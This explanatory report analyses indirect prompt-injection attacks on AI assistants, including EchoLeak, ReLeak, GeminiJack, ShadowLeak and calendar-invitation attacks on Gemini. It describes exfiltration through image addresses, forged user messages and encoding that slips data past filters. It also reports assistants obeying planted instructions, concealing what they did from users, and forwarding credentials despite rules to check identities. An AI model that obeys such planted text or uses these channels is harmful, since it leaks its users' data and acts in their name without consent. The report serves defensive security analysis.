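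One proposal is to judge actions by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient's test results may go to their doctor, for instance, but not to their employer. For an assistant, the relevant facts are who is asking, who will receive the result, whose information is involved, what kind of information or action it is, and on whose authority the assistant would act. An attacker can lie about any of these facts or, without misrepresenting them, argue that the action is in the user's interest, perhaps because an important client is waiting.

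The proof compares a genuine request with an attacker's request for which the assistant sees exactly the same evidence. Because the assistant can't tell them apart, it must carry out both with the same probability, *p*, and so it wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An assistant that carries out only 5% of such attacks has to refuse 95% of the matching genuine requests. Training can change *p* but can't reduce both errors together.

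One test of current defences used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed by a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, while in the other it made an ordinary request. Two of Meta's filters for detecting prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little hard on the filters, which were given only the email and no information about what the user had authorised, but that limitation is also what the test was meant to show.

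The main email experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any mail. With the original emails, it sent mail in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of the model write the attacks. This copy had access to the assistant's standing rules and could revise an email after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

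Its first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the increase came from a better kind of attack and the rest from repeated attempts. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as real. Varonis also used a false identity, signing its email to an OpenClaw agent with a team leader's name. The best emails written for Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

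In the test with a 96.7% success rate, any email the assistant sent without authority counted as a success, even a polite confirmation. The result doesn't show that the same method would get an assistant to send out a password file. The attacker could also see the assistant's rules and reactions, which an outsider normally couldn't.

The best reply to the argument is that an assistant can use evidence beyond the text itself. If an email quotes an earlier message from the user, software can look for that message in the user's sent mail. It can also check a sender's identity cryptographically, compare a claimed approval with company records, or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can settle particular cases. They also say their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable pairs will always exist, since this depends on which checks an assistant has. But they argue that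 attackers can invent endless new contexts, and any set of checks covers only some of them.

I find that answer convincing for everyday actions but much less so for dangerous ones. The trade-off matters only if genuine requests resemble the attack. Many honest emails ask someone to confirm a meeting or pay an invoice, so an assistant that refused them all would be useless. But honest strangers hardly ever ask a mail assistant to send out the user's saved passwords, so it could refuse every such request and remain almost as useful. The argument also doesn't cover how often attacks succeed in practice, or how much damage the successful ones do.

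Clear limits from the user can also help. In another of the paper's tests, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do something the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also to write to someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But the colleague in these scenarios was honest, so the result doesn't show that a stated limit would work against a forged approval.

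## Data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email

Even if an assistant obeys a planted instruction, an attacker can steal data only if there is a way to send it out. In January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a worker's mail and files but could not send an email on its own. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, still got private data from Copilot to an outside server with a single email, in an attack called EchoLeak. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft has fixed all four, and there are no known victims.

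### How EchoLeak worked

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of those who discovered it. An outsider sends a worker an email containing instructions. Later, the worker asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and writing it into a web address in its reply.

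A web address can carry extra text, such as a search term, and whoever runs the server can record it. EchoLeak used the address of an image, which browsers load automatically. When the reply appeared on the worker's screen, the browser requested the image and sent the data as part of the address.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this. One, the XPIA ("cross-prompt injection attack") classifier, scans text for planted instructions before it reaches the model, but it let the email through. Ravia blames the training data, since planted instructions can come in any subject, tone or language and good collections of real examples are scarce.

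The next weakness was Copilot's design, which put a stranger's email and the company's own files into the same input. Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is narrower than "confused deputy problem", which also covers these cases. Ravia argues that narrow names help, because treating stack overflows separately from other memory errors let programmers develop a specific safeguard against them.

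Copilot also removes links to outside websites from its replies before the user sees them, but it missed the researchers' link, which gave them a one-click attack. Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, but the browser blocked the image because the attacker's server was not in the content security policy of Copilot's web page, a list of sites from which the browser may load material. Microsoft's own services were on the list, and some of them would contact an outside address on request. One of these services worked only if the worker first accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but another required no action from the worker beyond asking the original question.

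Copilot normally cites the sources for an answer, but in this attack it left out the email. The worker would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

The attack needed Copilot only to read the user's mail and files and show a formatted reply. A confirmation step before sending email would not have stopped it, because Copilot never sent any email.

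EchoLeak could take any data in the model's input at the time. That included the chat so far, anything Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files and Teams messages, and details such as the company's name. A question about a pending merger would therefore have exposed more than a question about the holiday calendar. Reddy and Gujral describe the attacker as making Copilot fetch internal files, but Ravia's first-hand account mentions only data already in the input.

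Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, so EchoLeak alone is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same email.

### The repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried and failed to block the routes the attack used across the affected apps. The company had a fix ready by April but delayed it when its engineers found more flaws in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim published the details on 11 June.

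Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought Microsoft had taken a very long time to fix the flaw. The heise article *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* suggests this was because the flaw was of a new kind and it took time to find the right people inside Microsoft. Gruss also expected similar flaws in other companies' agents.

Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes. Copilot now strips certain links and images from external email, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude external messages from some of Copilot's work. Excluding these messages is more thorough, but a sales team whose customers all write from outside the organization would find it hard to accept.

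Aim gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows both 9.3 and a base score of 7.5. The lower score is based only on the loss of confidential data and on the assumption that the harm stays within the flawed component. CVSS, the scoring system, adds points when a flaw in one component exposes something outside it, which arguably better describes an assistant that leaks the contents of a mailbox.

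Most organisations using Copilot were exposed until the flaw was fixed. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left them at risk, but Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because Copilot's reply didn't mention the email and the outgoing request could come from Microsoft's servers instead of the worker's computer. The assurance therefore depends largely on Microsoft's own records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It did work on a real product, but as far as anyone knows, only researchers ever used it.

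### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the team's three new attacks.

All three attacks begin like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's XPIA protections stopped none of them, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) reports that Copilot did not ask the worker to approve anything either. The attacks differ in how the data got out.

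In CVE-2026-124115, as in EchoLeak, Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its reply, and the browser loaded the image automatically. This time the request went through Microsoft's search service, Bing, whose servers passed the data to an outside server.

**A link in a saved file.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. In this attack, Copilot put a link containing private data into a new file. Microsoft's software then contacted the link while processing the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the worker never opened the file. A company that monitored only its employees' browsers would probably have missed the theft, because the request came from Microsoft's servers. The flaw is CVE-2026-124132.

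Copilot has a code interpreter that writes and runs short Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers broke that isolation, and Copilot ran code that sent private data directly to an outside server. The flaw is CVE-2026-78501.

Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, after first giving it 7.4. Antipov doesn't explain the revision. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that exposes confidential data beyond the faulty component scores 7.4 if the victim has to do something and 8.6 if not, so Microsoft may have accepted that the attack was zero-click.

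The code attack is the closest of these cases to remote code execution, because a stranger's email led a machine to run a program that served the attacker. But the program ran on Microsoft's servers, and the harm Cato demonstrated was data theft. Antipov does not report that the attack reached the worker's own computer. Companies can also add the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

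Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) matches each flaw to its fix.

| Attack | What carried the data | What contacted the outside server | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image address in the reply | A Microsoft service, at the browser's request | May 2025 |
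| ReLeak, code | A program Copilot ran | The code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | Link in a file Copilot created | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Image address in the reply | Bing, at the browser's request | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft fixed the code flaw within about four to seven weeks of Cato's report, and the other two flaws within about 12 to 16 weeks. It made all the repairs on its own servers, and according to its advisory, customers don't need to do anything. When Cato published its findings, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Two of the three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved", meaning their public records had not yet appeared.

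### What came back after the repairs

Cato, which sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in saying this, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft closed the outbound channel that EchoLeak used, and it fixed the code flaw much faster than it had fixed EchoLeak. But in 2026 an unread email could still get past the filter, sit beside private files in the model's input and direct what Copilot did with them, which were the same conditions that had made EchoLeak possible.

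The image channel also came back, even though Microsoft had been warned by an earlier attack, SearchLeak, that sent data out through Bing in a similar way. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by mid-June 2026, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), but ReLeak's Bing channel stayed open until 15 November. The earlier patch seems to have fixed another part of SearchLeak, or blocked only one way of using Bing.

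SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) was a one-click attack. The Next Web describes a link that opened Copilot's search with the attacker's instruction already in it. A victim who clicked it could lose emails and authentication codes. Reprompt, another attack found by Varonis, also needed one click. The attacker's server then sent further commands, so nobody could tell from the first instruction what the attacker would take, according to Varonis's account on the Cloud Security Alliance site. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which Varonis disclosed in August 2026, combined a malicious link with changes to the assistant's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Once the user clicks, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask a question that brings up the right email. Microsoft has patched all three vulnerabilities.

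SearchLeak also showed that one of Copilot's safeguards acted too late. The safeguard made images in a reply harmless, but only once the reply was complete. Varonis found that the browser, which displays a reply as it arrives, had already requested the image by then. A safeguard on outgoing data has to act before the browser displays any of the reply.

ReLeak's other two channels depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. A preview feature that appeared in autumn 2025 opened another channel (CVE-2026-24299), according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. These features don't look like ways to send a message, and a company deciding whether to allow them would probably consider their usefulness before the risk of data theft. Blocking Copilot from sending email would not have closed any of these channels.

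### Layers, and closing one channel at a time

Microsoft uses several layers of defence, so that one can fail without the data getting out. Most of them appear in the published attacks: the filter on incoming text, the removal of outside links, the browser's list of approved sites, the naming of sources and the sandbox around code. After EchoLeak, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company would add further "in-depth defenses" of this kind.

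If each of four layers of defence stops 90% of attacks, and each fails independently of the others, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. An attacker who studies the layers can do much better. Ravia's team worked on them one at a time, keeping what had got past one while looking for a way around the next, until they had a single email designed to get past them all. Multiplying the failure rates therefore gives a fair idea of the protection against crude attacks, but greatly overestimates it against skilled ones.

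Such attacks are also getting easier to find. Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws by directing AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An attacker with their own Copilot account could do much the same, although Microsoft might notice the repeated failures.

Closing outbound channels one at a time also does not lower the success rate of an attacker who knows of a channel that is still open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Copilot retrieves a planted email 30% of the time and obeys it in 10% of those cases. An attacker with a working channel then succeeds in 3% of attempts. If Microsoft closes two of three open channels, the rate is still 3% for anyone who knows about the third. Halving the share of retrieved planted emails that Copilot obeys would cut the rate to 1.5% for every channel, including undiscovered ones.

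Closing a channel still has an advantage that better filters and better-trained models lack. If Bing's servers block data from going to unapproved sites, no wording in an email can change that, whereas a model that ignores 99 planted emails may follow the instructions in the hundredth. The attacker must also find another channel, which takes skill and time even with help from AI agents.

The main problem is that Microsoft closed these channels only after researchers had reported them, while giving Copilot new abilities that could open more. Blocking contact with all outside addresses that Microsoft had not approved would cover unknown channels too. Copilot's browser policy and code sandbox were both meant to work roughly like this, but the policy failed because approved Microsoft services passed requests on to unapproved sites, and the sandbox failed because its isolation had a hole. A block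 of this kind has to apply to the whole route that the data takes, including every service that might forward it and every program that might later open a saved file.

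## Data theft from Gemini and ChatGPT through mail, invitations and shared files

Copilot is one of several assistants that have leaked data. Between August 2025 and January 2026, four security firms published attacks in which Gemini or ChatGPT gave away private data after reading a file, email or invitation from someone else. The firms demonstrated them in their own tests. Google confirmed two of the findings and OpenAI confirmed one.

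The attacks differ most in where the data leaves from, which determines who could notice the theft. When an assistant's reply contains an image, the user's browser fetches it, and the request crosses the company's network. When the assistant opens a web address itself, the request leaves from the provider's servers, where the company can't see it. The data can also stay inside the provider's service if the assistant writes it into something the attacker can read, such as a calendar event. EchoLeak relied on the user's browser to start the transfer, while two of the ReLeak attacks sent data out from Microsoft's servers without involving the browser.

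### Images on the user's screen

Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, answers employees' questions by searching Gmail, Calendar, Docs and any other sources the company has connected. On 8 December 2025, the security firm Noma published an attack on it called GeminiJack.

The attacker put instructions in a Google Doc, an invitation or an email and shared it with someone at the company. When an employee later searched for something on the same subject, such as the company's budgets, Gemini retrieved the planted text along with the genuine documents and ran the extra searches described in it. As in EchoLeak, Gemini put the results into an image address, which the browser then requested.

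SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the employee never had to open the planted item and still got the information they had asked for. Noma also pointed out that an attacker could share a document without triggering a notification.

The extra searches seem to have let GeminiJack reach more data than EchoLeak. The attacker chose the search terms, such as "confidential" or "salary". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that the company chooses in advance which sources Gemini can search, and Gemini can then access them for every query. A question about budgets could therefore lead to a search of the legal department's correspondence, if Gemini was allowed to read it.

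Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, writes that an attacker could use a single planted item to take years of email, a full calendar and entire document repositories. Gemini may have been able to search that much, but it could hardly send it all out in one reply, because the model has to write the stolen text into a web address, and both replies and addresses have length limits. Those limits would do little to protect a company from an attacker who wants only one password or the price in one contract.

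The company could have detected the request because it came from the employee's browser, but it was unlikely to. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a monitoring system that doesn't decrypt it can identify the server the browser contacted but not the rest of the address, which contained the data. A single image request also looks much like the thousands of others a browser makes in a day. Noma says the attack set off no traditional security tools.

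Press accounts differ on when Noma told Google. SecurityWeek gives May 2025, while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives June. Paganini gives the date as "05/06/25", which may explain the difference, since Americans would read it as 6 May and Europeans as 5 June. Google confirmed receipt of the report in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and had resolved the flaw by November. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the vulnerability.

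Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems. It also fully separated the assistant from Vertex AI Search, a Google product for building search tools, which had the same weakness. According to Noma's blog post, the fix addresses the core problem, which is that instructions and content get confused. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Given how current models work, Google more likely limited the harm from this confusion than eliminated the confusion itself.

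Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, from August 2025, describes a similar leak from ChatGPT, but the victim had to start it by uploading a document containing tiny white text and asking ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT instead followed instructions in the hidden text. It searched the victim's connected Google Drive, found API keys (passwords that programs use to log in to online services) and put them into the address of an image.

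Zenity calls the attack zero-click because the user does nothing more after uploading the file. It doesn't meet the usual definition, because the user has to give the assistant the attacker's file. TechSpot reports that an attacker could share the file through Google Drive, but Zenity's account describes only an upload. A rule against uploading strangers' files would have prevented the attack that Zenity demonstrated, although many people use ChatGPT to help them get through documents other people wrote. The rule would do less against a dishonest colleague, who could plant instructions in files that co-workers already trust.

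OpenAI had a safeguard against this channel. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT sent its address to a checking service, which blocked Zenity's first attempt because the image was on an unfamiliar server. But the checking service accepted images from a large cloud storage provider, where any customer can store an image and log the requests for it, including any data in the address. Zenity's researchers stored an image there and found the keys in their log, so the data got out through a service that the safeguard allowed, as in EchoLeak.

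AgentFlayer's victim was more likely to notice the attack than GeminiJack's, because they had asked for a summary and got an image and a short reply, but by then the keys had already been stolen. The network monitoring at the victim's company would have shown even less sign of the theft than with GeminiJack, because the browser had contacted a well-known cloud service. Zenity gives no date for a report to OpenAI or for a fix, and quotes no statement from OpenAI. It says only that OpenAI knew about the image channel and that its measures were not enough.

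### Requests from the provider's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode can leak data without displaying an image, because it can open web pages itself. OpenAI launched the mode in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and any connected accounts the user has included, then writes a report. In September 2025, the security firm Radware published an attack on it called ShadowLeak.

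Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. When the victim asked Deep Research to search that day's Gmail messages for information about a new employee, the agent read both the planted email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It took the employee's name and address from the genuine email and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. The agent didn't ask for approval, and the victim's screen showed no sign of the transfer.

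Radware needed several attempts, and OpenAI's protections stopped the early ones. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. Radware then found that persuading the model was fairly easy, but getting the request out was harder. The agent treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Later versions of the email sometimes got the agent to open the address, but not always with the data attached. The final version instructed the model to encode the data first, so that later checks received a meaningless string instead of a name and address.

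A filter that looks for personal data in outgoing requests is therefore unreliable if the model can rewrite the data before the filter checks it. Checking the destination is more reliable, because the data has to reach a server that the attacker can read, whatever form it takes. Radware found that OpenAI restricted which sites ChatGPT could load images from, but saw no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open. Such a restriction is harder to design for a research agent, which has to open pages that nobody has approved in advance.

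Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests. The rate applies only when the victim has connected Gmail, allowed web browsing and asked a question that covers the planted email. An attacker writing to strangers would have succeeded far less often, since many of them would never have used Deep Research on their mail.

A company could not have seen ShadowLeak steal an employee's data. Its web filters, browser rules and computer security software watch traffic from its own machines, but the request carrying the stolen data went straight from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker. The user received a research report, as expected. Anyone investigating the theft afterwards would have had to rely on OpenAI's records.

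This also limits how far customers can follow Radware's main recommendation, which is to monitor an agent's actions continuously and block any that don't fit the user's request. OpenAI could do this for Deep Research, but a customer who can't see the agent's web requests can't judge them. Companies can follow Radware's other suggestion, which is to strip hidden text and suspicious formatting from emails before the agent reads them. However, Radware considers this much less effective, and it doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

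Radware demonstrated the theft only through Gmail, but argues that the same pattern applies to every connector that brings in text, including those for Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. This is plausible because the stolen data left through the browsing tool, which worked the same way wherever the planted text came from.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The fix did not end data theft through ChatGPT's connectors. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* describes a later group of attacks, called ZombieAgent, that also used them.

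Gemini had a similar gap. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, from Tenable, another security firm, describes how planted instructions could make Gemini open an outside web address and send it the user's location and saved personal details. Gemini didn't ask the user to confirm, and Google's protections against leaks through images didn't cover the browsing tool. Tenable reported this on 16 April 2025, and Google has since blocked it.

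Tenable's advisory shows that Google was already protecting Gemini against data leaks through images in April 2025. But when Noma tested Gemini Enterprise, which businesses use for their internal documents, a month or two later, data could still be leaked this way. Levi told TechFinitive in *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* that Google had not filtered the HTML, the formatting language of web pages, in the assistant's output.

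### A calendar event that other people can read

An attacker can collect stolen data without running a server if the assistant can leave the data somewhere the attacker can read it. *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, by the application security firm Miggo, describes such an attack on Gemini's link to Google Calendar. Miggo published it on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

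The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the events in the calendar, including the attacker's. It then summarised the user's meetings for a day the attacker had chosen and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the user only that the time was free.

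Miggo says the attacker could see the new event and read the summary under many companies' calendar settings. Google Calendar lets people mark a meeting as private, which hides its details from others who can see the rest of the calendar. The attack got around this because Gemini could read the private meetings on the user's behalf and copy their details into an event without that protection.

How much this matters depends on who can see the calendar. Companies often let colleagues see the details of each other's events but show outsiders only when someone is busy, or nothing at all. Miggo doesn't explain which settings exposed the new event, so the attack may have been more useful to a dishonest colleague than to a stranger. It also exposed less data than the other three attacks could, since it reached meetings but not mail or files. A list of meetings can still be sensitive if it shows,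 for example, that the finance director is meeting a competitor's lawyers.

Network monitoring would not have helped, because the data never left Google's service. The user had more clues than in the other cases. The new event stayed in the calendar with the stolen summary inside it, although most people have little reason to open an event with a dull title. Gemini's reply was another possible clue. The attacker had fixed its wording in advance, so a user who knew they had a meeting on Saturday might have wondered why Gemini said they were free.

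Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed the invitation. Miggo attributes this to the instruction's wording, which resembled an ordinary user request and lacked the odd strings of characters that a filter can look for in attacks such as SQL injection. That is a good reason not to rely on filters, but Google's software could have caught the attack without judging the wording, because the instruction came from someone else's invitation and answering a question about a free Saturday doesn't require creating an event. Asking the user to approve the new event would at least have made the action visible.

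Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw before publication. Miggo doesn't say when it reported the problem or when Google fixed it. Miggo's example uses the date Saturday 19 July, which matches 2025, so the researchers were probably testing the attack about six months before they published it.

### What the attacks needed

None of the four attacks ran code on the victim's computer, so antivirus software had no harmful program to find. James Maude of the security firm BeyondTrust told TechFinitive that GeminiJack's planted commands contained none of the code or scripts that traditional security tools scan for. Each attack needed only an assistant that could read private data and a way to send that data out unnoticed.

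| Attack | What the assistant could read | How the data got out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeminiJack | Mail, calendar and documents connected to Gemini Enterprise | The user's browser loaded an image | May or June 2025 | By November 2025 |
| AgentFlayer | Files in a connected Google Drive | The user's browser loaded an image | No published date | No published date |
| ShadowLeak | A connected Gmail account | OpenAI's servers opened a web address | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
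| Miggo's calendar attack | The user's calendar, including private meetings | Gemini created an event that others could see | No published date | Before 19 January 2026 |

Only the calendar attack changed anything in the user's account. Removing Gemini's permission to create events would have stopped that attack but not the other three, which used abilities that sound harmless, such as searching, displaying an image and opening a web page.

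## Unwanted actions in the user's name

An attacker who wants an assistant to act in the user's name needs it to have permission for that action but, unlike a data thief, doesn't need an outbound channel. Assistants that can write as well as read may send emails, delete files, cancel meetings, switch on a heater or use a website where the user is already signed in. Blocking outgoing data doesn't prevent this harm, because the action itself does the damage even if nothing comes back to the attacker.

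Other people also assume that the user took the action. A colleague has good reason to trust an email from the user's address, and a shop will charge the user's saved card. The user can easily restore a deleted calendar event but can't reliably take back an email that someone has already read.

### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examined what an attacker could do to an ordinary user of Gemini on the web, on a phone or through Google Assistant. In most of their demonstrations, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. When the user later asked about the week's events, Gemini read that title along with the titles of genuine events.

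Gemini had a coordinating model and a separate agent for each service, such as Calendar or Google Home. Google had designed Gemini so that the calendar agent couldn't start the home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the event title the attacker had written, to the coordinating model, which could start any agent. When the user thanked Gemini for the list of events, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts and homes.

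On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. In one demonstration, it started Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Gemini's permission to open Zoom thus let the attacker use Zoom's camera access. In another, Gemini opened a web page, which revealed the phone's rough location and began downloading a file.

The paper lists 14 scenarios, but the researchers demonstrated only 11. They argued that phishing and a self-spreading email worm would work by similar means, and they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration for disinformation. In the data thefts they demonstrated, they took only the titles of six meetings and the subject line of one email.

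Users can keep strangers' invitations out by setting Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. But Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. That seems especially relevant to the home demonstrations, since a distant stranger would gain little from opening a victim's window.

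### Scoring the risk

The researchers adapted a risk assessment method from the car industry. They rated each scenario's impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and counted only the worst of the four ratings.

The likelihood rating was the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack scored 3 for needing only a laptop, 2 for needing the skills of a computing graduate, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for relying on an everyday request from the user. The average was 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". A grid combined impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

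| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; worm (not shown) |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing (not shown) |
| High | Abusive replies; switching on the boiler; switching on lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding events; starting a file download |
| Low | Disinformation (not shown) |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, but their list has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. The higher figure would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because they counted video streaming twice, once for the demonstration through an invitation and once for the one through an email.

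"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to attempt. None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the attacker's instructions, and the researchers published videos of successful attacks without success rates. Even if every likelihood were one level lower, all ten scenarios would still be high risk or worse, and if it were two levels lower, five would be. Some of the impact ratings are more debatable. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could photograph the user through them, while the risk of burglary alone would have made the rating very high.

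### Google's confirmation step

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google improved its detection of suspicious links and planted instructions, and began requiring the user's approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, connected devices or more than one app. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for approval.

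A clear confirmation step would have stopped the home demonstrations, because someone who has just asked about meetings has no reason to approve opening a window. Confirmation protects users less when the attacker's action resembles what they asked for. Google reran the researchers' attacks with many variations and concluded that its defences worked. It also called the attacks "theoretical", although videos show them working on real accounts.

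Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good set of defences would make every attack "unlikely" and leave no risk above medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level knowledge of AI and months of preparation. Their estimate looks too optimistic. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Yair, one of the three researchers, used planted text in phone notifications to get round Google's new defences, including the check that the user had agreed to an action. He found the weakness by trial and error and reported it on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed in November that an improved filter stopped the attack. This was only an indirect test of the estimate, because Google's defences were not exactly the set the researchers had assessed.

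Google has since moved its confirmation rules and its limits on which tools can run one after another into a central system that engineers can update without retraining a model. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### A believable request from a colleague

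OpenClaw leaves such confirmation rules to the person who sets up the agent. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* describes four phishing tests on an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy, including the one in which it forwarded mock access keys to a supposed team leader. Pinchy monitored a Gmail inbox and handled emails as they arrived, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*.

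Varonis ran the tests with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also compared two sets of written instructions, one covering ordinary office work and another that warned about phishing and told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

| Email | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A "team leader" needs access to a company system during an apparent emergency | Sent cloud keys, database logins and SSH logins | Also sent them |
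| A "colleague" working from home needs the latest customer list | Sent data on 247 invented customers | Also sent it |
| A fake company offers a $100 gift card | Opened the site and entered made-up login details, then recognised the fraud | Refused immediately |
| A fake timesheet app asks for access to the Google account | Investigated the app and stopped before granting access | Also stopped |

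Varonis gave the agent only partial credit for the timesheet test because the agent visited the suspicious site while investigating, which can expose it to whatever the attacker has put there.

The agent was good at spotting fake websites but poor at questioning a person's identity. The strict instructions changed the result of the gift card test but not the results of the two requests from apparent colleagues. After forwarding the keys, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning log that it had broken the rule about checking identities. Such a rule is only more text for the model to weigh against the apparent emergency. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro about entering data on outside sites, but the false colleagues deceived both models. Varonis reports what happened in each test but not how many times it ran them, so the results don't give a success rate.

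Varonis uses the term "agent phishing" for attacks in which a plausible request arrives through a normal channel and the agent acts on it before checking who sent it. It reserves "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in data, although the usual definition covers both. Varonis accepts that some of its own tests do not fit clearly into either category.

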